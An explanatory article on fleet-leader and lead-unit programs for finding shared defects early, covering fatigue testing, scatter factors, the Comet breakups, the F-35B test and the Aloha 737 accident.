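# Lead units and fleet-leader programs: finding shared defects in a few units before they spread

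## What is a lead unit, and what is it meant to find?

A lead unit is a machine that its owner runs harder, ages faster or inspects sooner than the others in a fleet of near-identical machines, so that a fault common to all of them is found in it first. Aircraft makers, navies, space agencies and nuclear utilities all use lead units, under various names. Software companies do something similar when they give a new version to a small group of users before everyone else.

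The need for lead units comes from standardization. An operator who buys many of the same machine can keep one stock of spare parts, train staff once, and apply a lesson from one machine to all the rest. France's nuclear fleet is a large example, with 56 reactors of a few standard types in operation at the start of 2026, besides the newer one at Flamanville, according to ASNR, the French nuclear safety regulator. The annual report for 2024 from its predecessor, ASN, says the utility EDF saves work by reviewing what all the reactors of a type have in common, then applying the results to each reactor at its own periodic safety review.

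However, uniformity also means that a flaw in design, manufacture or maintenance found in one French reactor could affect every other, as ASNR points out. Something close to this happened when engineers found stress corrosion cracks (cracks that grow in metal under tension in a corrosive environment) in the piping of several reactors, and EDF had to suspend several of them at once. A *generic defect* is a flaw in design, material, manufacture or procedure that many or all members of a fleet share. It can put the whole fleet out of action in the same month, whereas faults in a fleet of dissimilar machines tend to occur separately, leaving the healthy machines to carry the load.

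### Measuring the lead

Suppose a factory owns 100 identical pumps, and the damage that matters comes from starting and stopping them. The engineers therefore count *cycles*, or repetitions of the loading that causes fatigue. A cycle is one start and one stop for a pump, and usually one flight, including its pressurization, for an airliner. Ninety-nine of the pumps go through 1,000 cycles a year, but Pump 1 is on a busier line and goes through 3,000.

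Pump 1 is the *fleet leader*, the unit in service with the most hours, cycles or other damaging exposure. Its *lead margin* is how far it is ahead of the others. After a year, the margin is 2,000 cycles, which an ordinary pump would take two years to accumulate.

Which unit leads a fleet depends on the measure of usage. In the 1980s the US Navy ran a program of extra inspections on its most heavily used F/A-18 fighters. The measures of usage included the number of arrested landings, in which a cable stops the aircraft, and an index of fatigue at the root of the wing (Lindsay, 1986, *Statistical Aspects of the F/A-18 Age Exploration Program*). The fighter with the most carrier landings may not be the one whose wings have bent the most, so a fleet can have one leader for its landing gear and another for its wings.

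### Five ways to be ahead

A *test article* is a complete structure or engine that engineers load on the ground to imitate service, and that never enters service itself. NASA kept several for the space shuttle's steering and maneuvering engines. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Fleet Leader Program at WSTF*, staff there had since 1989 put complete propulsion subsystems through simulated flights and through the maintenance periods between flights, looking for failures that come with age before they reached the shuttles. They also filled a thin-walled propellant tank with pressure and emptied it again, over and over, and then examined the metal for fatigue. (NASA called these rigs fleet leaders, although they never flew. Lindsay keeps the term for aircraft in service, which is the sense it has here.)

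A test article can build up use faster than a unit in service because testing doesn't depend on passengers, weather or missions. Engineers can also raise the stress to bring failures on sooner. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* explains that this works only when the higher stress produces the same failures as ordinary use, and that each kind of failure speeds up by its own factor. For example, a rig that applies twenty years of pressurization in two years does not also produce twenty years of rust.

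The fleet leader in service has the opposite strengths. It rusts at the natural rate, is exposed to real weather, and is maintained by real mechanics. But its lead over the other units is limited by how much more its owner uses it, and any failure happens while it is in service.

The first unit of a design is ahead of the others in calendar time. In the nuclear industry this is the *lead plant*, the first reactor of its design to be built or operated. It can expose mistakes in drawings, construction and start-up procedures long before anything has had time to wear. Its lead margin is the time until the next plant reaches the same stage. Little of that time is left if builders start the second and third plants while the first is still under construction.

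Lead units can also be components of a working system. Nuclear utilities test new fuel designs by loading a few *lead test assemblies* into a reactor core that otherwise contains familiar fuel. This exposes the new fuel to real operating conditions while limiting any leaks from it to a few assemblies.

Finally, a company can give its product to a small share of users first. In a *staged release*, successively larger groups receive it, and the company decides between stages whether to continue. In one form, the canary release, a small share of live traffic gets the new version and the company compares that traffic with the rest. Software doesn't age and every copy is the same, but people use it differently, so the early group is ahead of the others only in the variety of uses it has already tried.

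### Early, random and wear-out failures

Reliability engineers sort failures by when in a product's life they happen, usually using the *bathtub curve*, a plot of failure rate against age. The failure rate starts high and drops quickly, stays flat for a long time, and rises again at the end. NIST says the early period of falling failure rates lasts several weeks to a few months, and that most systems spend most of their lives on the flat part.

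The three stretches have different causes. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* attributes early failures to poor manufacturing, workmanship and quality control. IEEE's *Early Life* explains that the failure rate then falls because the weak units fail first, leaving sounder ones. Random failures, which the handbook calls chance failures, happen when an unusually high load meets an unusually low strength, and they can occur at any age. Wear-out failures come from damage such as fatigue and corrosion, and become more frequent as the damage accumulates.

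Sources disagree about how far real equipment follows this curve. NIST says people have repeatedly found it across a wide variety of mechanical and electronic products. Yet Reliabilityweb's *US Navy analysis of submarine maintenance data* cites three studies, from United Airlines, Broberg in 1973 and the US Navy in 1982, in which the full bathtub shape fitted only 3 to 4 percent of the equipment sampled. Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, the United Airlines engineers who wrote *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), identified six patterns, including the bathtub. Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, adds that the bathtub is a sum of three other curves. This partly reconciles the two views, since a large population with many ways of failing could follow a bathtub curve even if hardly any single part in it does. The curve seems safe enough to use as a list of three kinds of failure,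 but it is a poor forecast for a particular pump or valve.

Being older helps a lead unit reveal a defect early only if the defect depends on age. Suppose the control boxes of all 100 pumps share a fault that stops a pump about once in 50,000 cycles, regardless of its age. The chance of seeing such a random failure depends on the total amount of running, and most of that happens outside the lead unit. Pump 1, the fleet leader, runs 3,000 cycles a year, while the other pumps run 99,000 between them. The first stoppage is therefore 33 times as likely to happen on one of the other pumps as on pump 1.

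| Lead unit | Early failures | Random failures | Wear-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test article | Only those in its own build | Seldom; one or a few units on test | Its main use, for the loads the rig applies |
| Fleet leader | Mostly behind it already | Only by luck | Yes, including corrosion and rough handling |
| First of a design | Yes, if design or procedure is to blame | Only by luck | Yes, if it stays ahead for long enough |
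| Small trial batch | Yes, if later batches share the cause | Seldom; the batch is small | Yes, if it stays in for a full working life |
| Small share of users | Yes, faults that common uses trigger | Better, if the share is large | Does not apply to software |

The fleet leader is poor at revealing early failures because a unit that broke down in its first month and left service could never become the oldest in the fleet. The leader's good early record is therefore partly a result of selection.

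It is also easy to infer too much from one unit's long survival. AIN (2026), an aviation trade publication, quotes Nowlan and Heap's objection that an operating period is meaningless as a "life" unless it comes with a probability of survival. If pump 1 reaches 20,000 cycles, the engineers know that one pump can last that long, but they don't yet know what fraction of the 100 will. According to AIN, Nowlan and Heap's work helped shape the airline industry's later method of planning maintenance, which lets manufacturers use data from aircraft in service to adjust inspection intervals.

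### A flaw in every unit and a flaw in a few

Suppose the designers of the pump drew one corner too sharply, and every pump's casing will crack there at about 9,000 cycles. Pump 1 reaches 9,000 cycles at the end of its third year, when the others are at 3,000 and have about six years left before they crack. Lead units exist to find this kind of flaw. One lead unit is enough here because any of the 100 pumps would crack at the same point, and pump 1 reaches it first.

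Suppose instead that the corner is sound, but five of the 100 pumps have bearings made from a bad batch of steel, and these bearings seize at about 4,000 cycles. Pump 1 has a 5 in 100 chance of being one of the five. It will most likely pass 4,000 cycles after sixteen months with nothing wrong, reassuring the engineers, and then five ordinary pumps will seize in the fourth year. Even ten lead units, picked at random, would miss the bad batch more often than not.

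Bad batches do occur in practice. *Impact of Early Life Failures in Services of Engineering Asset Fleets* lists them, along with harsh environments and inadequate maintenance, among the reasons industrial machines' useful lives differ so much from what their designers expected. Its fleet simulation accounts for how far the bad batch has spread. Since many early failures come from mistakes of this sort in individual units, the better defense against them is to run every unit for a while before delivery, which is called burning in. Records of where each part came from also help, because they let an operator go straight to the other four pumps once the first has seized.

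The same records matter when the lead unit reveals a problem. A seized bearing in pump 1 could mean five bad pumps or a hundred, and somebody has to open other pumps to find out which.

### What a useful warning requires

A lead-unit program needs four things: a unit that is representative of the fleet, enough of a lead over the rest of the fleet, an inspection that can detect the flaw, and someone with the power to stop or repair the other machines. If any of these is missing, the flaw can still reach the rest of the fleet.

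A lead unit is meant to represent what the rest of the fleet will become with more use, rather than the fleet as it is today. Lindsay argues that the most heavily used F/A-18s were a poor sample of the aircraft then flying, but a reasonable sample of what those aircraft, perhaps including some not yet built, would become at the same level of use. Lindsay acknowledges that this is an assumption, since the aircraft were not chosen at random. It would fail if later aircraft had a different fitting at the place in question or flew a different sort of mission.

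The lead margin must leave enough time to fix a defect after finding it. In the example of the cracking casing, the factory had six years to understand the crack, design a stronger casing and fit it to the other 99 pumps, which is generous. If those pumps had run at 2,900 cycles a year against pump 1's 3,000, the warning would have come only about five weeks ahead. US airworthiness law sets a minimum margin for new airliners. Under LegalFix's *Section 25.571*, a 2019 text of the fatigue rule for large airplanes, until the fatigue test is complete, no airplane may exceed half the cycles that the test article has accumulated. If the test article has been through 40,000 simulated flights so far, no airplane in service may exceed 20,000.

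Inspection is the condition that operators can most easily take for granted. Lindsay's arithmetic shows that if inspectors find nine flaws out of every ten, a fleet in which 10 percent of the aircraft have a flaw will appear, on average, to have it in 9 percent. That error is small, but if inspectors miss the flaw on a single lead aircraft, the operator gets no warning. Another difficulty is what NIST calls the paradox of reliability analysis, which is that a more reliable product produces fewer failures to learn from. A test in which 5 units out of 10 fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. One answer is to take an old machine apart and look for damage that has not yet become failure. The US rule on aging airliners, in the text that omb.report reproduces, allows for this. Manufacturers must support the life they set for a structure with tests and analysis and, where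 available, with service experience, either alone or combined with the results of dismantling airplanes that have made many flights.

Aviation rules establish some of the power to act in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) requires makers of new transport airplanes to show, with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking at many sites will not occur within the airplane's intended service life. The FAA's *WFD Final Rule*, in force since January 2011, adds a ceiling called the limit of validity, up to which the manufacturer must demonstrate that the airplane will be free of widespread fatigue damage. Operators may not fly the airplane beyond this limit unless the manufacturer or another applicant has used new evidence to win approval for a higher one.

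Reactors are harder to stop because a country may have no other source for the electricity. ASNR considers it essential that the French electricity system keep enough margin to withstand losing several reactors at once to a serious generic flaw.

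## How does a full-scale fatigue test stay ahead of aircraft in service?

A full-scale fatigue test puts a complete airframe in a rig through simulated flights far faster than an airline could fly real ones. For example, a tank that pressurizes a cabin with water can complete a cycle in about a minute. The test airframe should therefore crack years before any passenger aircraft is old enough to do so. Gaining this lead mostly requires keeping the machinery running. Predicting the lives of several hundred other airframes from the life of one is harder, and two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 after a test had made their designers too confident in such a prediction.

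### How metal fatigue works

Fatigue is the cracking of metal under repeated loads. When an airliner climbs, cabin pressure stretches its skin, and when it descends, the skin relaxes. No single flight does visible harm, but over many flights tiny cracks start where the stress is highest, typically at a rivet hole or the corner of a window. They grow with further flights until the remaining metal can't carry the load.

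The engineers who advised the British inquiry into the Comet accidents explained that, as a general rule, the closer a repeated stress comes to the stress that would break a part at once, the fewer repetitions the part survives (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP*, 1955). They added that steel can endure a low enough stress indefinitely, but aluminum alloys generally cannot. An aluminum airframe therefore wears out eventually even if it is flown gently, and the test is meant to show roughly when that will happen and where the airframe will crack first.

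### Running the test

The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), which advises manufacturers on how to comply with the US fatigue rule, recommends testing a production airframe or a large part of one. The test article's materials, dimensions, joints, coatings, sealants and assembly sequence should match those of the aircraft delivered to customers. Even seemingly minor details can matter. For example, a coating that protects metal against corrosion may shorten its fatigue life.

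Engineers then write the load sequence, using records from aircraft in service of how often gusts of each strength occur and how hard the aircraft land. They combine these loads into whole flights, from taxiing out to braking on the runway. According to the FAA, a typical sequence covers a tenth of the expected service life and is repeated throughout the test. For an airliner designed to last 60,000 flights, the sequence contains 6,000 flights, and the rig runs it 20 times to complete two lifetimes.

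They also edit the load sequence. They leave out loads too small to do damage, which saves time. They trim the rarest and highest loads too, because a single severe load can make the metal around a hole or corner last longer than it otherwise would.

During the test, jacks bend the wings while air or water pressurizes the cabin. Strain gauges, sensors fixed to the metal to measure how much it stretches, show where the stress is higher than the designers calculated. Technicians stop the rig at intervals to look for cracks. They repair any that would end the test early, although each repair makes the test airframe a little less like the aircraft it represents.

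According to AFGROW's *Damage Tolerance Test Articles*, part of an engineering handbook on aircraft structures, manufacturers may follow a durability test of two lifetimes of loading with a damage-tolerance test on the same structure. The second test checks whether the airframe can still carry its loads with cracks in it. Where real cracks are impractical to produce, the FAA accepts cuts made with a fine saw.

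Finally, engineers take the structure apart, opening the joints and examining the metal with magnifying glasses, penetrating dyes and electrical instruments. This teardown can reveal rows of small cracks under the rivet heads of an airframe that seemed sound after its last simulated flight.

### The Comet

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so the pressure difference across its cabin wall, 8.25 pounds per square inch, was about 50 percent greater than usual. De Havilland designed the cabin for two and a half times this working pressure and tested it to twice the working pressure, both well beyond what the rules required. The company believed that a cabin that survived such a test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. According to the Ministry of Transport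 and Civil Aviation, the Air Registration Board, which drew up Britain's airworthiness requirements, believed the same.

By mid-1953 engineers had begun to doubt this, and de Havilland resumed testing the front cabin section it had used earlier. It had already pressurized the section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and 2,000 more times to slightly above the working pressure. It now pressurized the section another 16,000 times. In September, after about 18,000 cycles in all, the skin failed at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the busiest Comet had made only about 800 pressurized flights by that July, and de Havilland expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 in its life.

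On January 10, 1954, the Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurized flights. The airline BOAC suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fatigue was more likely in the wings than in the cabin, because gusts load a wing many times in a flight and pressurization loads the cabin once. De Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. The Comets resumed passenger service on March 23. On April 8 another, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples after 900 pressurized flights, killing 21 people.

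The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, then tested the complete cabin of G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. Its engineers submerged the cabin in a tank of water, filled the cabin with water too, and pumped in more to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a burst does little damage, whereas compressed air would have made the cabin explode like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the crack began. The engineers also bent the wings to imitate gusts.

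After a further 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split from the corner of a window, at a total of about 3,060 flights (3,057 according to the captions on the inquiry's photographs). The cabin would probably have failed sooner in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing. P. B. Walker, head of the laboratory's structures department, suggested that the test's 3,060 flights might be equivalent to about 2,500 in service.

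Strain gauges then showed that the stress at the edge of the skin near the window corner was about 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight, about two-thirds of the metal's breaking strength. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over the surrounding two or three inches. An Italian fishing boat later brought up part of G-ALYP's cabin roof, which had signs of fatigue at a window corner. The court concluded that fatigue of the cabin had caused the Elba accident. Searchers recovered very little of the Naples aircraft, so the explanation for that accident rests mainly on its similarity to the Elba one.

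But the cabin section at de Havilland had lasted six times as long as G-ALYU, probably because the company had overloaded it first. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched beyond its elastic limit and stayed slightly longer. The surrounding skin stretched only elastically, so when the pressure came off it sprang back and squeezed the lengthened metal. Each normal pressurization after that had to overcome this squeeze before it could put the corners in tension, so the peak tension there was lower than in any Comet in airline service.

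Metallurgists call this kind of permanent stretching cold-working, and the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the section's long life largely to it. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation called it only a partial explanation. The court's advisers also noted that a stiff bulkhead closed off the open end of the test section, close enough to the windows that it could have changed the stresses around them. According to the FAA, a British rule of 1956 addressed both problems by requiring the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

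### From one airframe to a fleet

Even a perfectly representative test article gives only one life, and the lives of identical structures vary a good deal, partly because metal sheets differ slightly in thickness and no two rivet holes are quite the same. The court heard that when stresses are high, the longest-lived of many identical structures may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely satisfied that fatigue had caused the accidents. He thought that if G-ALYU's 3,000 flights were about average, it was improbable that two other Comets would both fail at around 1,000. Walker replied that lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights were well within the range suggested by experience.

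Engineers divide a tested life by a *scatter factor* to get a life that nearly every aircraft in service should reach. To derive the factor, they assume that lives are *log-normal*, meaning that the logarithms of the lives follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They test n articles to failure and average the logarithms of their lives.

This average varies from one set of articles to another, with variance σ²/n. The logarithm of the life of an aircraft in service varies around the same mean μ, with variance σ². Since the aircraft and the articles are independent, the variances add, and the difference between the two quantities has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). An aircraft fails too early if the logarithm of its life falls below the test average by more than log S, where S is the scatter factor. To keep the chance of this small, log S must equal z standard deviations of the difference:

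log₁₀ S = zσ√(1 + 1/n), so S = 10^(zσ√(1 + 1/n))

The value of z depends on the acceptable risk and is 2.33 for a risk of 1 in 100. If σ is 0.14 and the engineers test one article, the factor S is about 2.9, so an article that lasts 90,000 flights would support a life of about 31,000 flights. Testing a second article reduces the factor only to 2.5, and even an unlimited number leaves it at 2.1, because the aircraft in service would still differ among themselves. This helps to explain why manufacturers seldom pay for a second complete airframe. Increasing σ to 0.20 has a larger effect, raising the factor for a single article to about 4.6.

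The formula assumes that the lives are log-normal, that the engineers know σ before they start, and that the test article is a random member of the same population as the fleet and carries the same loads. *Development of a Scatter Factor Applicable to Aircraft Fatigue Life* (1966) supports the assumption of log-normal lives with a review of many fatigue tests, and finds that σ is constant within a certain range. Young (1981), at Lockheed-California, studied how σ varied across more than 1,800 groups of test specimens. No single statistical distribution best described the variation in every set of groups. A value of σ taken from other structures is therefore an estimate, and a poor estimate could change the result more than the choice between one test article and two.

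The 1 in 100 figure is an average over all the articles the manufacturer might have tested. With σ at 0.14, about one article in 44 lasts at least 1.9 times the typical life. If the manufacturer tests one that lasts 1.9 times as long and divides its life by 2.9, about a tenth of the fleet will have failed by the resulting limit. A stricter standard, 95 percent confidence that 99 percent of aircraft will survive, raises the factor to about 3.6. The FAA asks for these levels of confidence and survival in data on the scatter of materials. Some parts, such as landing gear, may have to be replaced at a fixed age because designing them to tolerate cracks is impractical. For these, the FAA starts from a factor of 3.0 and adjusts it for the number of articles tested, the severity of the test loads and other matters.

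The safe limit for the Comet depends heavily on σ. Dividing G-ALYU's 3,060 flights by 2.9 gives a limit of about 1,060, which would have grounded G-ALYP in time but not G-ALYY, which failed at 900. Starting from Walker's figure of 2,500 instead gives about 860, just low enough to have grounded both in time. The lives of the three Comets suggest a σ of about 0.27, which would raise the factor to about 8 and lower the limit to fewer than 400 flights. That estimate is rough, because it comes from very few aircraft, two of which are in the sample only because they failed. Even with the smaller σ and a fully representative cabin section, de Havilland's 18,000 test cycles would have supported only about 6,200 flights, not the 10,000 the company expected.

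### Flying before the test is finished

Testing an airliner for two or three lifetimes can take years, and a manufacturer has to start selling aircraft before the test ends. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 25.571, the FAA may certify a design while the full-scale test is still running, provided it has approved a plan for finishing the test and no aircraft exceeds half the cycles completed on the test article. This limit rises as the test proceeds. The FAA advises manufacturers to complete enough test cycles before certification to cover at least one calendar year of operation.

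The rule effectively sets a minimum speed for the rig. Suppose the busiest airline flies each aircraft 2,000 times a year. For the first aircraft to enter service with a year's flying left before its limit, the test article must already have completed 4,000 cycles. The rig must then add at least 4,000 cycles a year to keep that margin. If the rig stops for long repairs, the limit stops rising while the aircraft continue to accumulate flights.

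A factor of two is less than the 2.9 that the formula gives. If σ is 0.14, then when the article fails, an aircraft with exactly half as many cycles has about a 6 percent chance of having failed already. That would be far too lax for a permanent limit, but it is easier to defend for a temporary one, since most aircraft will be well below the limit and the article may have a long way to go before it fails. The rule also requires that most of the structure, if cracked, can carry reasonable loads until inspectors find the cracks. But the rule can't correct for an unrepresentative article. De Havilland's 18,000 test cycles would have allowed each Comet 9,000 flights, seven times as many as G-ALYP had made when it broke up.

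### Many small cracks at once

Inspectors can usually find a single long crack before it becomes dangerous, but they are less likely to find twenty short ones in a row of rivet holes. Each short crack would be harmless alone, but if they join up, the panel can fail suddenly. The FAA defines *widespread fatigue damage* as cracks in many places at once that are large enough and close enough together that the structure no longer has its required strength. The cracks may all be in one part, such as a long joint between two skin panels, or in several adjacent parts, such as neighboring frames. The FAA considers this damage certain in any airplane that flies long enough without having the affected structure modified or replaced.

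Because inspection alone is not enough, the FAA also requires a limit of validity, which caps an airplane's flights or hours. The manufacturer starts with a candidate limit, often the life it designed the airplane for. Its engineers list the parts of the structure at risk, looking especially for details repeated over large areas at similar stress, then use the full-scale test and the teardown to check each one. If a part falls short of the candidate limit, the manufacturer can specify replacements or modifications, change the design, or accept a lower limit.

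The length of the test determines how much work airlines will have to do. By convention, engineers treat the life of a single test article as the fleet's average, then divide it by safety factors, following FAA guidance. Suppose a manufacturer wants a limit of 60,000 flights. If the article completes 180,000 cycles without widespread damage, dividing by three gives 60,000, and airlines won't have to do any mandatory work to address such damage before the limit.

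If the manufacturer stops the test at 120,000 simulated flights, the minimum that the FAA recommends for this limit, dividing by three gives 40,000. Airlines may then have to replace or modify the parts at risk at 40,000 flights. Where inspection for small cracks is practical, they can instead inspect from 40,000 and put off the modification until 60,000. The manufacturer does a third less testing, but airlines may have to do more maintenance.

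### The F-35B

The half-the-cycles rule limits how much each airliner flies, but not how many airliners the factory builds. *Concurrency* means building or deploying the fleet while the lead units are still being tested. It can leave an operator with hundreds of aircraft that are young enough to fly safely but already contain the same defect. The F-35 fighter is an example, especially the F-35B, the US Marine Corps version, which takes off from short runways and lands vertically.

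An F-35 has a planned life of 8,000 flight hours. In November 2010 the F-35B's fatigue-test airframe, BH-1, developed cracks after only about 1,500 simulated hours (*Cracking found in F-35B bulkhead*, Australian Aviation, 2010). The cracks were in the rearmost of five forged aluminum bulkheads, the heavy cross-frames that carry the engine and attach to the wings. According to Lockheed Martin, engineers noticed unusual readings from the test instruments and ordered a special inspection, which found the cracks (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2010).

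Christopher Bogdan, who later headed the F-35 program, blamed the cracking on an earlier effort to save weight. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had taken about 3,000 pounds out of the F-35B's structure and had changed bulkhead 496 from titanium to aluminum. The aluminum bulkhead was cracking under strain. The Air Force's F-35A and the carrier-based F-35C had meanwhile survived one and a half lifetimes without findings that called for significant structural change, even though computer models had predicted major ones. This suggests the weakness was particular to the F-35B's structure.

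The program halted the F-35B test in December 2012, after an inspection at 7,000 hours found several more cracks, these in a bulkhead flange on the underside of the fuselage. It ended the test in February 2017, after 16,000 hours, or two lifetimes. By then the F-35B article had so many repairs and modifications that the program no longer considered it representative of production aircraft, according to a Pentagon account reported by The War Zone, a defense news site. The F-35A and F-35C articles went on to 24,000 hours, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Pentagon report reveals the F-35 faults found by test engineers*.

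F-35 production began before the fatigue tests were finished. At the end of 2012, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, reported that the program was starting the fifth of 11 initial production lots when only the F-35A test article had completed one lifetime of testing. The program did not expect any version to complete two lifetimes before late 2014. A year before that report, DOT&E had already listed one problem of concurrency, or building aircraft while still testing them, as the need to plan and pay for structural modifications so that early aircraft could reach their required service life.

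Aircraft built early may never provide all the flying time planned for them. In 2019, The War Zone's *USMC's Older F-35Bs May Only Be Able To Fly Around A Quarter…* reported a Pentagon warning that the oldest F-35Bs might last only 2,100 of the 8,000 flight hours the Marine Corps had planned on. If so, the Marines might have to start grounding or retiring jets as early as 2026.

The program redesigned the structure that carries the wing loads through the fuselage, and aircraft from the ninth production lot onward have the new version. Testing the old article could not show how long the new structure would last, so the program contracted for a second test article. When DOT&E reported the purchase, the second article had no production or delivery date. Like the early F-35Bs, the later ones were therefore in service ahead of the durability test of their own structure.

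DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the program in fiscal year 2025, contains no result from the second test article and no revised life for the early F-35Bs. It recommends funding modifications to the aircraft used in operational tests, including changes to their life limits. By the end of September 2025, the US services had received 812 F-35s of all three versions.

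## What do the most heavily used aircraft in a fleet reveal?

The most heavily used aircraft can reveal damage that their designers did not expect to see for decades, if ever. Boeing designed the fitting that helps attach the wings of its 737NG airliners to last 90,000 flights, according to AVweb's *FAA Orders Inspections Of 737NGs Over 'Pickle Fork' Cracks*. But in 2019 cracks turned up in an aircraft that had made about 35,000 flights, and airlines then had time to look for the same cracks in hundreds of others. In 1988, by contrast, a heavily used 737 lost part of its roof in flight after inspectors missed cracks they could have found.

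### Working out which aircraft leads

An operator first needs a record of how each aircraft has flown. The logbook gives hours and cycles, but how severe the loads were is harder to establish, so air forces also record accelerations or strains during flight. The US Air Force's structural integrity standard, MIL-STD-1530, requires this kind of record-keeping, which it calls individual aircraft tracking.

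Engineers can combine flights of different severity by adding up the share of a part's life that each one uses. If a wing fitting would last 20,000 rough flights at low level or 60,000 smooth ones at high altitude, each rough flight uses 1/20,000 of its life and each smooth flight uses 1/60,000. An aircraft with 10,000 rough flights has used half the life of its fitting, while one with 24,000 smooth flights has used 40 percent. The first aircraft is therefore the leader for this part, although it has made fewer than half as many flights. The sum is approximate because it ignores the order of the loads, which made a large difference to the Comet's test section.

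Corrosion needs a separate list, since it depends mainly on age, climate and upkeep. An old aircraft based near the sea may have the worst corrosion in the fleet even if it seldom flies. A sensible sample therefore includes several aircraft near the top of each list, and inspectors look at different parts of each aircraft.

### When to look, and how often

Inspectors also need to know when to start looking for cracks (the inspection threshold) and how long to wait between later inspections (the repeat interval). The FAA explains the reasoning in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (November 2019), one of its orders on the 737NG cracks. All airplane structure has an initial period in which engineers do not expect fatigue cracks. After that, safety depends on *damage tolerance*, inspectors' ability to find and repair a crack before the structure becomes too weak to carry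 the legally required loads.

Suppose a crack takes 7,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can see to a dangerous one. Inspecting every 3,500 flights gives inspectors about two chances to find it. If they find nine cracks out of ten each time, they will miss one in a hundred both times. If they find only half, they will miss a quarter. This assumes the two inspections are independent, which they aren't if the crack lies outside the area the instructions cover. If cracks grow twice as fast as the engineers calculated, inspectors will have only one chance.

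The FAA added damage tolerance to its fatigue rule in 1978. Many airliners already in service had met older requirements, so manufacturers drew up supplemental structural inspection programs for them. The 737's program was due to take effect by November 1985, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the 1988 accident. It covered only the structure where finding damage required a new, specific inspection. It left out the thin fuselage skin because engineers believed any serious crack there would be obvious. Metal straps under the skin were supposed to stop the crack, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out gradually. Several tests and the record of aircraft in service had seemed to support this.

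### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737-200 was leveling off at 24,000 feet on a flight from Hilo to Honolulu when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people.

The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of about 24 minutes each. An airliner that spent the same number of hours on two-hour trips would have made fewer than 18,000 flights. Anyone ranking the world's 737s by hours could easily have passed over this one, but it was a "high-cycle" aircraft, as Nall, a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told reporters in the *Los Angeles Times*' *FAA Order Curbs Use of Older 737s*. For the skin of a pressurized cabin, cycles matter more than hours. (On very short flights the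 cabin may not reach full pressure, which makes each cycle somewhat less damaging.)

Aloha scheduled its heaviest inspections by flight hours, every 15,000 hours rather than the 20,000 that Boeing recommended. But its aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed, so they made about one and a half times as many flights between inspections as Boeing's schedule intended. The NTSB gives the same figure in *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the airlines' trade association. Inspectors also took eight years to cover the whole aircraft under Aloha's schedule, which the NTSB considered too long to catch corrosion early.

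The defect was in the joints where one skin panel overlaps the next. On the first 291 aircraft, of which this was number 152, Boeing relied on glue to carry the load across the joint. The glue was difficult to apply, and some areas bonded poorly or not at all. Moisture got in and caused corrosion, which separated the panels further. Once the glue had failed, the rivets had to carry the load. Stress was unusually high at the sharp edges of the rivet holes in the upper skin, and cracks started at many neighboring rivets. All 291 aircraft shared this design, but the bad bonds occurred at random, so a sound joint on one heavily used aircraft did not mean that the joints on the others were sound.

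There had been warnings before the accident. Operators had reported corrosion in the joints as early as 1970, and Boeing introduced a new joint in production two years later. By 1987 operators had also found fatigue cracks in joints at four places on the fuselage. Boeing's bulletin covered joints all around the fuselage, but the FAA required inspection only of the two S-4 joints, one on each side. The joint that failed on the Aloha aircraft was the left S-10, and cracks had already appeared at the right S-10 on other aircraft.

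At the NTSB's hearing, an FAA employee said the agency had chosen S-4 because its statistics suggested cracks were most likely there, and because a wider inspection would take a lot of work. Starting there was reasonable, but the order set no later deadline for inspecting the other joints. The NTSB listed the order's narrow scope among the factors that contributed to the accident.

The inspection failed even at S-4. In November 1987, Aloha's inspectors saw cracks in this aircraft's right-hand S-4 joint, and mechanics made two repairs. Maintenance staff said they had also checked the panel's other rivets with eddy currents, a method that finds small cracks by their effect on an electric current in the metal. The maintenance records contain no entry for this check. After the accident, investigators found cracks between the two repairs that were visible to the naked eye, and many more that an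 eddy-current check should have found.

The NTSB doubted that people could do this work reliably in the conditions at Aloha. The order required inspectors to look closely at about 1,300 rivets from scaffolding or the top of the fuselage, sometimes with ropes tied to the hangar roof to prevent a fall. An inspector who has seen hundreds of sound rivets comes to expect the next one to be sound. The inspector who found the S-4 cracks had received two hours of formal training in such methods. Aloha usually had no spare aircraft, so its staff did most of the work overnight, knowing that every aircraft had to fly the next day. The airline had also divided the heaviest inspection into 52 separate packages, so nobody saw the condition of the whole aircraft at once.

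Information about the lead aircraft also did not reach the regulator. Boeing had evaluated Aloha's maintenance and noted the deteriorated condition of its high-cycle 737s, but preferred to discuss the findings only with the airline. The FAA's inspector for Aloha was denied access to them. After the accident, investigators examined the outside of the airline's other 737s and found bulging skin, popped rivets or similar damage along the joints of almost every one, and two were beyond economical repair.

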